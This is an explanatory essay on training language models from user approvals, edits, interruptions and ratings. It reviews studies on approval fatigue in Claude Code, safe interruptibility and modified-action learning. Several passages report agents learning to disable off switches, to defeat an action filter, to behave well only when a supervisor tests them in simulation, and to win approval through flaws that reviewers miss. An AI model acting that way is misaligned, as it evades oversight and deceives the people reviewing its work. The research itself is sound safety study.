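This rule gives every suggestion a label, but it also penalises suggestions that take longer to read. Suppose programmers eventually accept 50% of long suggestions, but 40% of those acceptances take more than ten seconds. The logged acceptance rate will be 30%. If they accept 35% of short suggestions, all within ten seconds, training will favour the short ones.

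Missing responses do less harm when they have nothing to do with the suggestion. If programmers are away from their desks for 10% of suggestions, every recorded acceptance rate falls by a tenth and the suggestions stay in the same order. But the lower rates can still affect whether the model makes a suggestion at all. With the 25% threshold that Cursor used as an example, a suggestion with a true acceptance rate of 27% would have a recorded rate of 24.3%, so the model would learn not to show it.

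RLinf's experiment used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score completions because the team didn't have enough real users, so it didn't test the ten-second rule. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the training system can work when every output gets a reward, but not that it can work when users don't respond.

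Meta has treated the lack of a reaction as a negative label when training on data from a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They labelled a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the rest would be labelled 0, including many that users were presumably happy with. The team built a dataset of a million examples, raised the share of hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict hearts.

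Despite the crude labels, the reward model predicted the results of live tests well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during those tests. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in her second week were 8% higher. But this is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may simply give it more hearts.

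Users mostly give hearts in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing, so a missing heart on an answer about tax means very little. This matters less for training than it might seem, because Han and colleagues' method generates four answers to the same prompt and updates the model with the selected one. A topic that lowers the score of all four answers doesn't change which one is selected.

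Missing hearts are a bigger problem when they depend on the content of the answer. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

A developer can also put unclear responses in a separate category. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to label 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. The team instructed the model to choose "neutral" when a signal was ambiguous. Excluding the rounds in which engineers first described a task, 76.6% of the responses were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

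The Qwen Team explains this imbalance by noting that users usually go straight to their next request when the assistant has done well. Heule and Katz consider the same behaviour a strong sign of success. If a satisfied engineer says only "now add a login page", one company could therefore record a neutral label and another a positive one.

The team's most successful training method applied a version of KTO to segments of a conversation. It trains the model to make approved segments more likely and rejected ones less likely, and to imitate neutral ones, so an unclear response has roughly the effect of mild approval. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model trained this way solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

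Discarding the rejected work was less successful. Ordinary fine-tuning on everything gave an average score of 41.8% on three benchmarks. Removing the rejected segments lowered it to 37.2%, and giving them half the normal weight lowered it to 35.1%, but giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. Removing whole conversations that had ended in failure or abandonment brought no significant gain. The Qwen Team concludes that rejected segments still contain useful material, like the five correct lines in the date example. Because the scores don't change steadily with the weight, the best weight could be different for another dataset.

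### Pre-approved actions and users who opt out

Some actions run without anyone judging them, such as a script that a developer has told an agent not to ask about again. The log may still record an accept, as Claude Code's does. A training system could treat that accept as a reward, discard it, or score the action by its result.

None of the sources here tested how these choices affect a model, but the arithmetic resembles that of Composer's broken calls. Suppose an agent can delete old files with a command that needs approval or with a script that a saved rule covers. The user would approve the command 70% of the time, so with rewards of 1 and −1 the command earns an average of 0.4. If automatic accepts count as 1, the script always earns more. If the system drops them, the script earns 0, which is more than the command earns only when the user would refuse the command more than half the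 time, and those are the actions that a person most needs to see.

Pre-approval also changes what the remaining responses mean. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts, approving 99% of the 80 routine ones and 70% of the 20 risky ones. Her overall approval rate is about 93%. If she pre-approves the routine actions and the log omits them, her recorded rate falls to 70%, although neither she nor the agent has changed. An agent trained on the remaining prompts would also not learn which routine actions waste time.

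When users opt out of training, all their responses are missing. Their choice doesn't depend on any single output, so the model can't learn to cause opt-outs as Composer learned to cause invalid calls. But their absence can still change which output training favours. In the earlier example of a flawed but plausible output, users approved the sound answer 60% of the time and the flawed one 80% of the time. Suppose those rates apply to only 60% of users, and the other 40% are careful professionals who approve the sound answer 80% of the time and the flawed one 20% of the time.

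| Whose responses enter training | Approval of the sound answer | Approval of the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 68% | 56% |
| Only those of the less careful users | 60% | 80% |

If the professionals opt out, or have business accounts that the company excludes by default, training favours the flawed answer for everyone. Companies don't appear to have published comparisons of how these groups respond, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. A developer who knows how the groups differ can partly correct for the missing responses.

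Jackson and colleagues consider a related effect useful. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, and they point out that training on a specific population's interactions naturally adapts the model to that population. By the same logic, a general model adapts to the users whose interactions remain in the data. RLinf suggests validating its system first on users who opt in to experiments, who may not be typical either.

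Longer tasks will probably leave more gaps. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result. But one verdict will have to cover hundreds of actions, most of which the user never saw.

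### Who gets the credit for a repaired draft?

Suppose an assistant can write either of two drafts. Draft A has a flaw that the reviewer always repairs, and the final text is worth 1.0. Draft B has no obvious flaw, so the reviewer approves it unchanged, and the final text is worth 0.8. The log contains both the original drafts and the final texts, so the developer has to decide which to credit.

| Training rule | Draft A | Draft B | What the model learns to write |
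|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the final value to the proposal | 1.0 | 0.8 | Draft A, with its flaw |
| Subtract an edit cost of 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.8 | Draft B |
| Imitate the final text | Repaired version is the example | Draft B is the example | The repaired version of A wherever the reviewer repaired A |

Crediting the final value to the proposal is reasonable if the reviewer will always be there and her time costs nothing, because starting from A then gives the best result. But she may miss flaws. Suppose the unrepaired draft is worth 0.3. If she overlooks the flaw 10% of the time, A is still worth 0.93 on average, and the rule still favours it until she misses the flaw more than about 29% of the time. If the company later lets the assistant send its drafts without review, each one will be worth 0.3 when it could have been worth 0.8.

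Subtracting an edit penalty favours B only if the penalty is more than 0.2. A penalty based on the number of changed words could easily be too low, as with the wrong day in Ana's email, and it doesn't include the time the reviewer spent finding the mistake.

Imitation avoids rewarding the flaw, and if it works, the model produces a text worth 1.0 without help. But plain imitation trains the model to produce the repaired version of A and draft B as often as each appears in the data, without favoring either. The model can also reproduce a repair only if it had the information the repair was based on.

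### Learning from interruptions

A reviewer who stops an action creates a similar problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns 0. If each task takes equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Its owner still wanted it to carry boxes, and shut it down only to protect it from the rain.

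Deleting the interrupted attempts can create the opposite bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short technical note, gives an example with two actions. If we ignore a discount for delay, the first is worth 1/2. The second earns 2/3 unless it leads to a bad state, which lowers its average to 1/3. If a person always interrupts in the bad state and the developer deletes those attempts, only the good outcomes remain and the second action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then switches to it and needs interrupting more often. According to the note, the bias can persist even if the person occasionally doesn't interrupt in the bad state.

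The same thing could happen to a coding agent. If users cancel a risky database change whenever it starts to go wrong, and the training system drops cancelled runs, the remaining runs will make the method look reliable. Heule and Katz report that Cursor classifies tool calls that users abort separately from timeouts and model mistakes. Cursor uses these categories to find bugs, and Heule and Katz don't describe how the calls affect training. A training system would need a similar distinction to avoid this bias.

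Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment, such as rain. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action, meaning the reward that will follow if the agent takes it and then carries on. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next step, while Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if a person imposed it.

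Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can still learn the best uninterrupted behaviour in a finite environment where every state remains reachable. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, so the probability of an interruption has to start below 1 and rise slowly. Ordinary Sarsa lacks this property because its estimates include the interruptions, but it gains the property if those estimates instead use an action sampled from the agent's own policy. They leave open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient training used for many language models.

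### Proposed and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount for later rewards, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. Langlois and Everitt add a function,

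*P_A*(*a* | π, *s*),

which gives the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the proposed policy, and the probabilities after modification form the executed policy. If nobody intervenes, the two are identical.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a file with probability 0.6, move it with probability 0.3 and ask a question with probability 0.1. If a rule forbids deletion and scales up the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1, the executed probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The function that turns proposed probabilities into executed ones can also depend on the agent's whole policy, for example if a supervisor tests the agent in a simulation before allowing it to act.

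In an ordinary decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different policies when someone modifies the agent's actions.

| Objective | Algorithm in the experiments | What it assumes about the next action | Effect of modifications on the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those with more total reward | Nothing | It adapts to modifications of current and later actions |
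| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The agent takes the best available action | It ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The agent takes an action from its proposed policy | It ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed action is the one that counts | It ignores modifications of the current action but adapts to later ones |

The last objective doesn't always have a solution, and Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only for cases where one exists. For Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, the proofs also assume that the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action.

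An agent can change its present choice to avoid triggering a modification, or it can move to a state in which modifications are less likely, for instance by disabling an off switch. Reward maximisation gives an incentive for both, while the empirical policy value gives one only for the second.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in small environments. In one, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10% of the time it gets the task it didn't choose. In either task it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives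 −3.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
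| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would earn 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies earned more by finding a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their very low scores, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

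Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In another environment, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In a third environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the others avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's modifications also ignores damage to the agent's ability to act, unless the designer treats that damage as part of the environment.

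These environments have only a handful of states and the agents were not language models, so applying the results to approval interfaces is an inference. The closest match is the choice between drafts A and B. If a training system credits the final value to the proposal, the reviewer becomes part of the process that produces the reward. Policy-gradient training then maximises reward by pushing the model towards whichever proposal has the highest value after her repairs, which here is draft A. If the system instead treats the final text as the model's action, it assigns the value of 1.0 to the repaired version, much as Q-learning assigns a reward to the action that was executed. So in a one-step task, the developer may be able to control whether the model adapts to the reviewer by choosing which text receives the reward.

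Rewarding an agent for a whole session of many steps could also encourage it to reach situations where fewer of its actions need approval. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions, so the concern has some experimental support. But that filter was software, and a person who notices the pattern can change the rules.

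The theory is also least complete for policy-gradient methods, the kind of training that Cursor uses. In an additional experiment, Langlois and Everitt compared REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, with other algorithms. The environment had three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and tended to execute whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies mostly proposed the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its proposals almost equally between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt state that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise description to future work.

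## Do approvals reflect what people judge?

The training methods described so far treat pressing Approve as a judgment of the proposal. That is reasonable if Ana has read the draft, has an opinion about it, and is answering the question the developer thinks she is answering. Experiments cast doubt on all three assumptions, although most participants were paid to rate text or play games and weren't approving a model's work in a real product.

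### Changing the question

Researchers usually struggle to check whether an answer matches a person's judgement, because they can't see the judgement. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), got around this by teaching people what to value. Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. In the simplest version, each move loses one point, each coin gains one, and reaching the destination gains 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths with the same starting point. The researchers knew the scoring, so they could check how people used it, while the learning algorithm had to infer the scoring from the answers alone.

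People who know the scoring can still compare paths in different ways. Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from its destination. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, so it scores −3 + 2 = −1 and ends ten moves away. Path B goes three moves in the right direction, so it scores −3 and ends four moves away. Path A has the higher score so far, which is called the *partial return*. But if there are no other coins, the best possible final score is −1 + 50 − 10 = 39 after path A and −3 + 50 − 4 = 43 after path B. The amount by which a path lowers the best possible final score is called its *regret*, which is four points for path A and zero for path B.

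The usual formula gives the probability of choosing a path as σ(*d*), where *d* is the path's advantage and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO. Someone who compares the paths' scores so far chooses path A with probability σ(2), or 88%. Someone who compares regret chooses path B with probability σ(4), or 98%. If someone chooses path B because she compares regret, but the algorithm assumes that she compares scores so far, it could infer that she dislikes coins.

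Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards comparing paths by either score so far or regret. Some participants saw one of these figures for each path on the screen, without any instruction to use it. Others had a lesson on calculating one of the figures and using it to compare paths. In a third experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for score so far) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

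In one follow-up, people had the lesson in the delivery game and then compared paths in a different game. In a second, the grid had tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and one group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question meant to make them consider the expected final result. The last column of the table shows whether rewards learned from the steered answers led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

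| What changed | Intended comparison | People (steered/control) | Did answers shift as intended? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Score so far | 39/42 | Yes | Better |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Better |
| Lesson | Score so far | 10/10 | Yes | Worse |
| Lesson | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Lesson, then a different game | Score so far | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
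| Lesson, then a different game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Better |
| Question | Score so far | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Question, with random tunnels | Expected result | 10/10 | Not significantly | Better |
| Question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the figures had a clear effect, but a real product couldn't display them, because a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need to ask anyone. Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and sometimes unexpected. For example, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted answers towards regret instead of the expected result.

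The lesson on regret didn't carry over to the second game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble focusing than people taught to compare the scores earned so far. People also tended to compare regret even without a lesson, so there was less room for improvement.

In one case, people answered as intended but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this to comparisons of scores so far, which don't always determine the reward. For example, if two paths have the same length and neither reaches the destination, adding two points to every move doesn't change how they compare. But each move would then earn a point instead of losing one, so the vehicle would do best by driving around forever.

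Most of these experiments used very small groups, and the researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without a statistical test. Still, the rewards improved in most cases, which suggests that a question's wording can affect what a system learns. On an approval screen, "Run this command?" and "Is this the right next step?" might produce different labels for the same command, but none of these experiments compared such questions.

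### Changing the layout

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how five screen layouts affected people's labels and the models trained on them. They randomly assigned 917 people to the layouts and asked them to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and all five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets.

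| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Every tweet for offensive language, then every tweet for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

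People used each label least often when both labels appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used each label less often if it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. The model trained on the single-screen labels was the least accurate at predicting offensive language, at 77.2% on labels from all five layouts combined, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Its predictions also differed more from those of the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with them was between 0.68 and 0.75, while their agreement with one another was between 0.86 and 0.90. The single-screen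 model was about average at predicting hate speech.

These differences are modest, and some disagreement would arise by chance even between models trained on the same layout. The researchers measured accuracy against other people's labels, so they can't say which layout is closest to the truth. But the layout did affect the models, and few experiments have varied only the interface and then measured the model.

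People using an approval screen start from a proposal. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar setup, in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the figures they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

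For developers who want edit pairs, asking for a correction with every rejection makes rejections more informative but probably also leads to more false approvals. Users already leave some flaws in because fixing them takes too much effort, and here people also approved figures that they might otherwise have flagged.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who favoured automation relied on it too much. If the same is true of approval screens, the users who are keenest on a product may give the least reliable approvals.

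### Rating one answer or choosing between two

A user who gives a thumbs up rates one output, while a user asked about a regenerated answer compares two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two formats give the same result. One group of 13 people rated individual answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 people saw the same answers in 500 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better answer or called the two equal. The researchers then used the ratings to work out a winner for each pair.

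| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

The researchers report that the formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one format gave a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

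Some of the disagreement must come from the two groups containing different people. Even with the same format, one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. But GPT-3.5 both rated and compared a much larger set of answers, and its ratings and comparisons also agreed on only 42% of pairs. The format therefore seems to matter by itself, at least for a language model.

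One reason may be that people notice different qualities in each format. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the same answer down for being dense.

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings or comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Training on comparisons raised the small model's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while training on ratings raised it to 39.2%. But when the judges rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 percentage points for comparisons and 5.0 for ratings. So training on comparisons did better only when the judges also made comparisons. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on approvals and then reports a higher approval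 rate, the improvement might look smaller by another measure.

Asking how much better an answer is can provide extra information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measures how much people would pay for the answer they prefer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer people chose. The amounts therefore follow a pattern a model can learn, but they may not measure quality accurately. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports the opposite result: reducing graded comparisons to a simple choice gave a better estimate of the true ranking. A more detailed scale probably helps only if people use it consistently.

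A developer can also combine formats. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), once people have compared several items, a rating of one can change the estimates for the others. If Ana says she prefers draft A to draft B and later gives B a thumbs up, the developer also has some evidence that A is good enough.

### Answering in order to teach an AI

People may also answer differently if they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. As on an approval screen, there are only two possible responses, and accepting is the easy way to benefit.

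Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to propose splits. In all five experiments, these people sought fair splits more often than the others, even when this meant giving up money and when they could not benefit from the AI's training. They kept doing this when they played again knowing that their responses would no longer train an AI.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, who divided sums of $1 to $6. In it, Kool warns that the participants' motive is unclear because the researchers didn't ask about it. The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, rather than a felt duty to make the AI fair.

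The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this explanation. This time, the AI would learn how to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Someone trying to maximise her earnings would accept unfair offers, because she would get the money now and train the AI to accept such offers later. Participants rejected them anyway, which suggests they were following their intuition.

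It isn't obvious which responses a developer should prefer. Someone who rejects an unfair offer because she is training an AI may be giving a better answer for a system that many people will use. But her answers aren't directly comparable with answers from people who don't know about the training, and most users of approval screens are probably thinking only about their own work. A notice beside the Approve button telling users that their approvals train the AI could therefore change the labels. If the habit lasts as it did in the game, removing the notice later wouldn't immediately reverse the change.

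### Is there an opinion to record?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value in an AI with what they reward, using the public dataset PRISM. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models, usually seeing several answers to the same prompt at once.

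Length, formatting and refusal language were not among the seven qualities in the survey, but they were at least as strongly related to the scores as text measures designed to capture those qualities. This doesn't prove that people were rewarding length for its own sake, because longer answers may have been more informative. But a model trained on the scores would learn length much more easily than factuality.

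The scores partly reflected people's priorities. Participants who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants had rated highly for it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on the matching text measure, which suggests that these measures did not capture much of what people noticed.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. The reasons people gave for their choices reflected their impressions of an answer more than its measurable features. If Ana says she approved a draft because it was helpful, she may be describing her impression accurately without knowing which features produced it.

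People may sometimes have no real opinion about an output. Survey researchers call the resulting answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train AI models are non-attitudes or opinions formed on the spot. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, or about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

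They looked more closely at 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were identical, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

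The researchers chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. Some of the variation may also arise because PRISM displays up to four answers together, and a plain greeting could deserve a lower score beside a better one.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

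These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. The scale could exaggerate the difference too, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would improve a trained reward model.

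They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Many approvals are of this kind. Ana will object to the wrong day whenever she notices it, and a developer will want her date function to handle dates before 1970 regardless of how the editor's question is worded. Opinions about whether an email is too curt are probably less stable, so approvals may be a more reliable guide to facts than to tone.

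Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and content of the prompts. But those people had agreed to spend their time rating prompts, while approval requests interrupt people who are using an agent to get other work done.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

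Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93% and warned of approval fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for review before it starts work.

The approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The contrast with plans doesn't prove that the format causes the difference in approval rates, because prompts and plans also differ in content. Many prompts cover a single routine command, such as running the tests. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it just to change one of them.

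Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

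The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than most users do. They may also have assumed that nothing serious could happen in a test environment. Real users might be more careful, although they answer far more prompts than a tester does in one session.

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts could have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

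Anthropic used these results to argue for automatic review. In auto mode, a separate model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Anthropic conceded in the earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

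Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts users still see. These may be riskier than average, which would make the high rate a little more worrying.

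### How informative is an inattentive approval?

Suppose that 1 in 100 permission requests is dangerous, that users reject 3% of all requests, and that they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous. Users reject 300 requests, including about 14 dangerous ones, and approve the other 9,700, including about 86 dangerous ones. An approved request therefore has about a 0.9% chance (86/9,700) of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review.

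In general, if *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that users catch and *r* the share of all requests that they reject, the chance that an approved request is dangerous is

*d*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*).

In every row of the table, *d* is 1% and *r* is 3%. In the first row, users reject dangerous requests no more often than any others. The last row is for a hypothetical careful reviewer.

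| Dangerous requests caught | Chance of danger if approved | Chance of danger if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.89% | 4.5% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.86% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 30.0% |

This calculation is only an illustration. It uses an invented 1% and combines a rejection rate from real users with a detection rate from paid testers. Anthropic's data do not show that anyone trains models on these approvals.

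If a developer did train on these responses, a single approval would be almost no evidence that a request was safe. A rejection would be more informative, but more than 95% of rejections would be of harmless requests. Thousands of responses together could still be useful. At the testers' overall detection rate, users would approve 86.4% of dangerous requests and 97.1% of harmless ones, so training would favour the harmless ones. After 50 or more prompts, the rates would be 95% and 97%, and a small difference in how useful or familiar the commands looked could affect approval more than whether they were dangerous.

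The approval rate also limits how much information the responses can contain, however carefully people read. When users approve 97% of requests, each response provides at most 0.19 bits on average, because the developer can nearly always guess it in advance. Users reject 39% of plans, which raises the limit to 0.96 bits. Responses to plans could be about five times as informative, although users may reject a plan because it is unsafe, unsuitable or just incomplete.

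The calculation also assumes that every dangerous request has the same chance of getting past the user. If some are easier to miss, users will approve those more often, and training on approvals will make them more common.

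## Does training on approval teach models to win approval?

Dangerous commands that users overlook are one example of outputs that look better than they are. An output's *approvability* is the probability that a given person will approve it through a given interface. Its *approval gap* is the difference between its approvability and how good it is when assessed more fully or later. If hurried users approve an answer 70% of the time, and experts with an hour to check it would approve it 40% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points.

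The argument that training can widen this gap has three premises:

1. Training on approvals favours the outputs that are most approvable.
2. Approvability depends on what the reviewer can see and check, as well as on how good the output is.
3. Some of the outputs a model might produce have flaws that the reviewer can't see or check, and outputs with these flaws are approved more often than outputs without them.

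If all three premises are true, training will make those flaws more common. The first describes what the training methods are designed to do, and the experiments on layout and inattention support the second. The third needs checking in each case, because an approval gap alone isn't enough. If users approve every answer 10 points too often, training still favours the same answers as it would without the gap.

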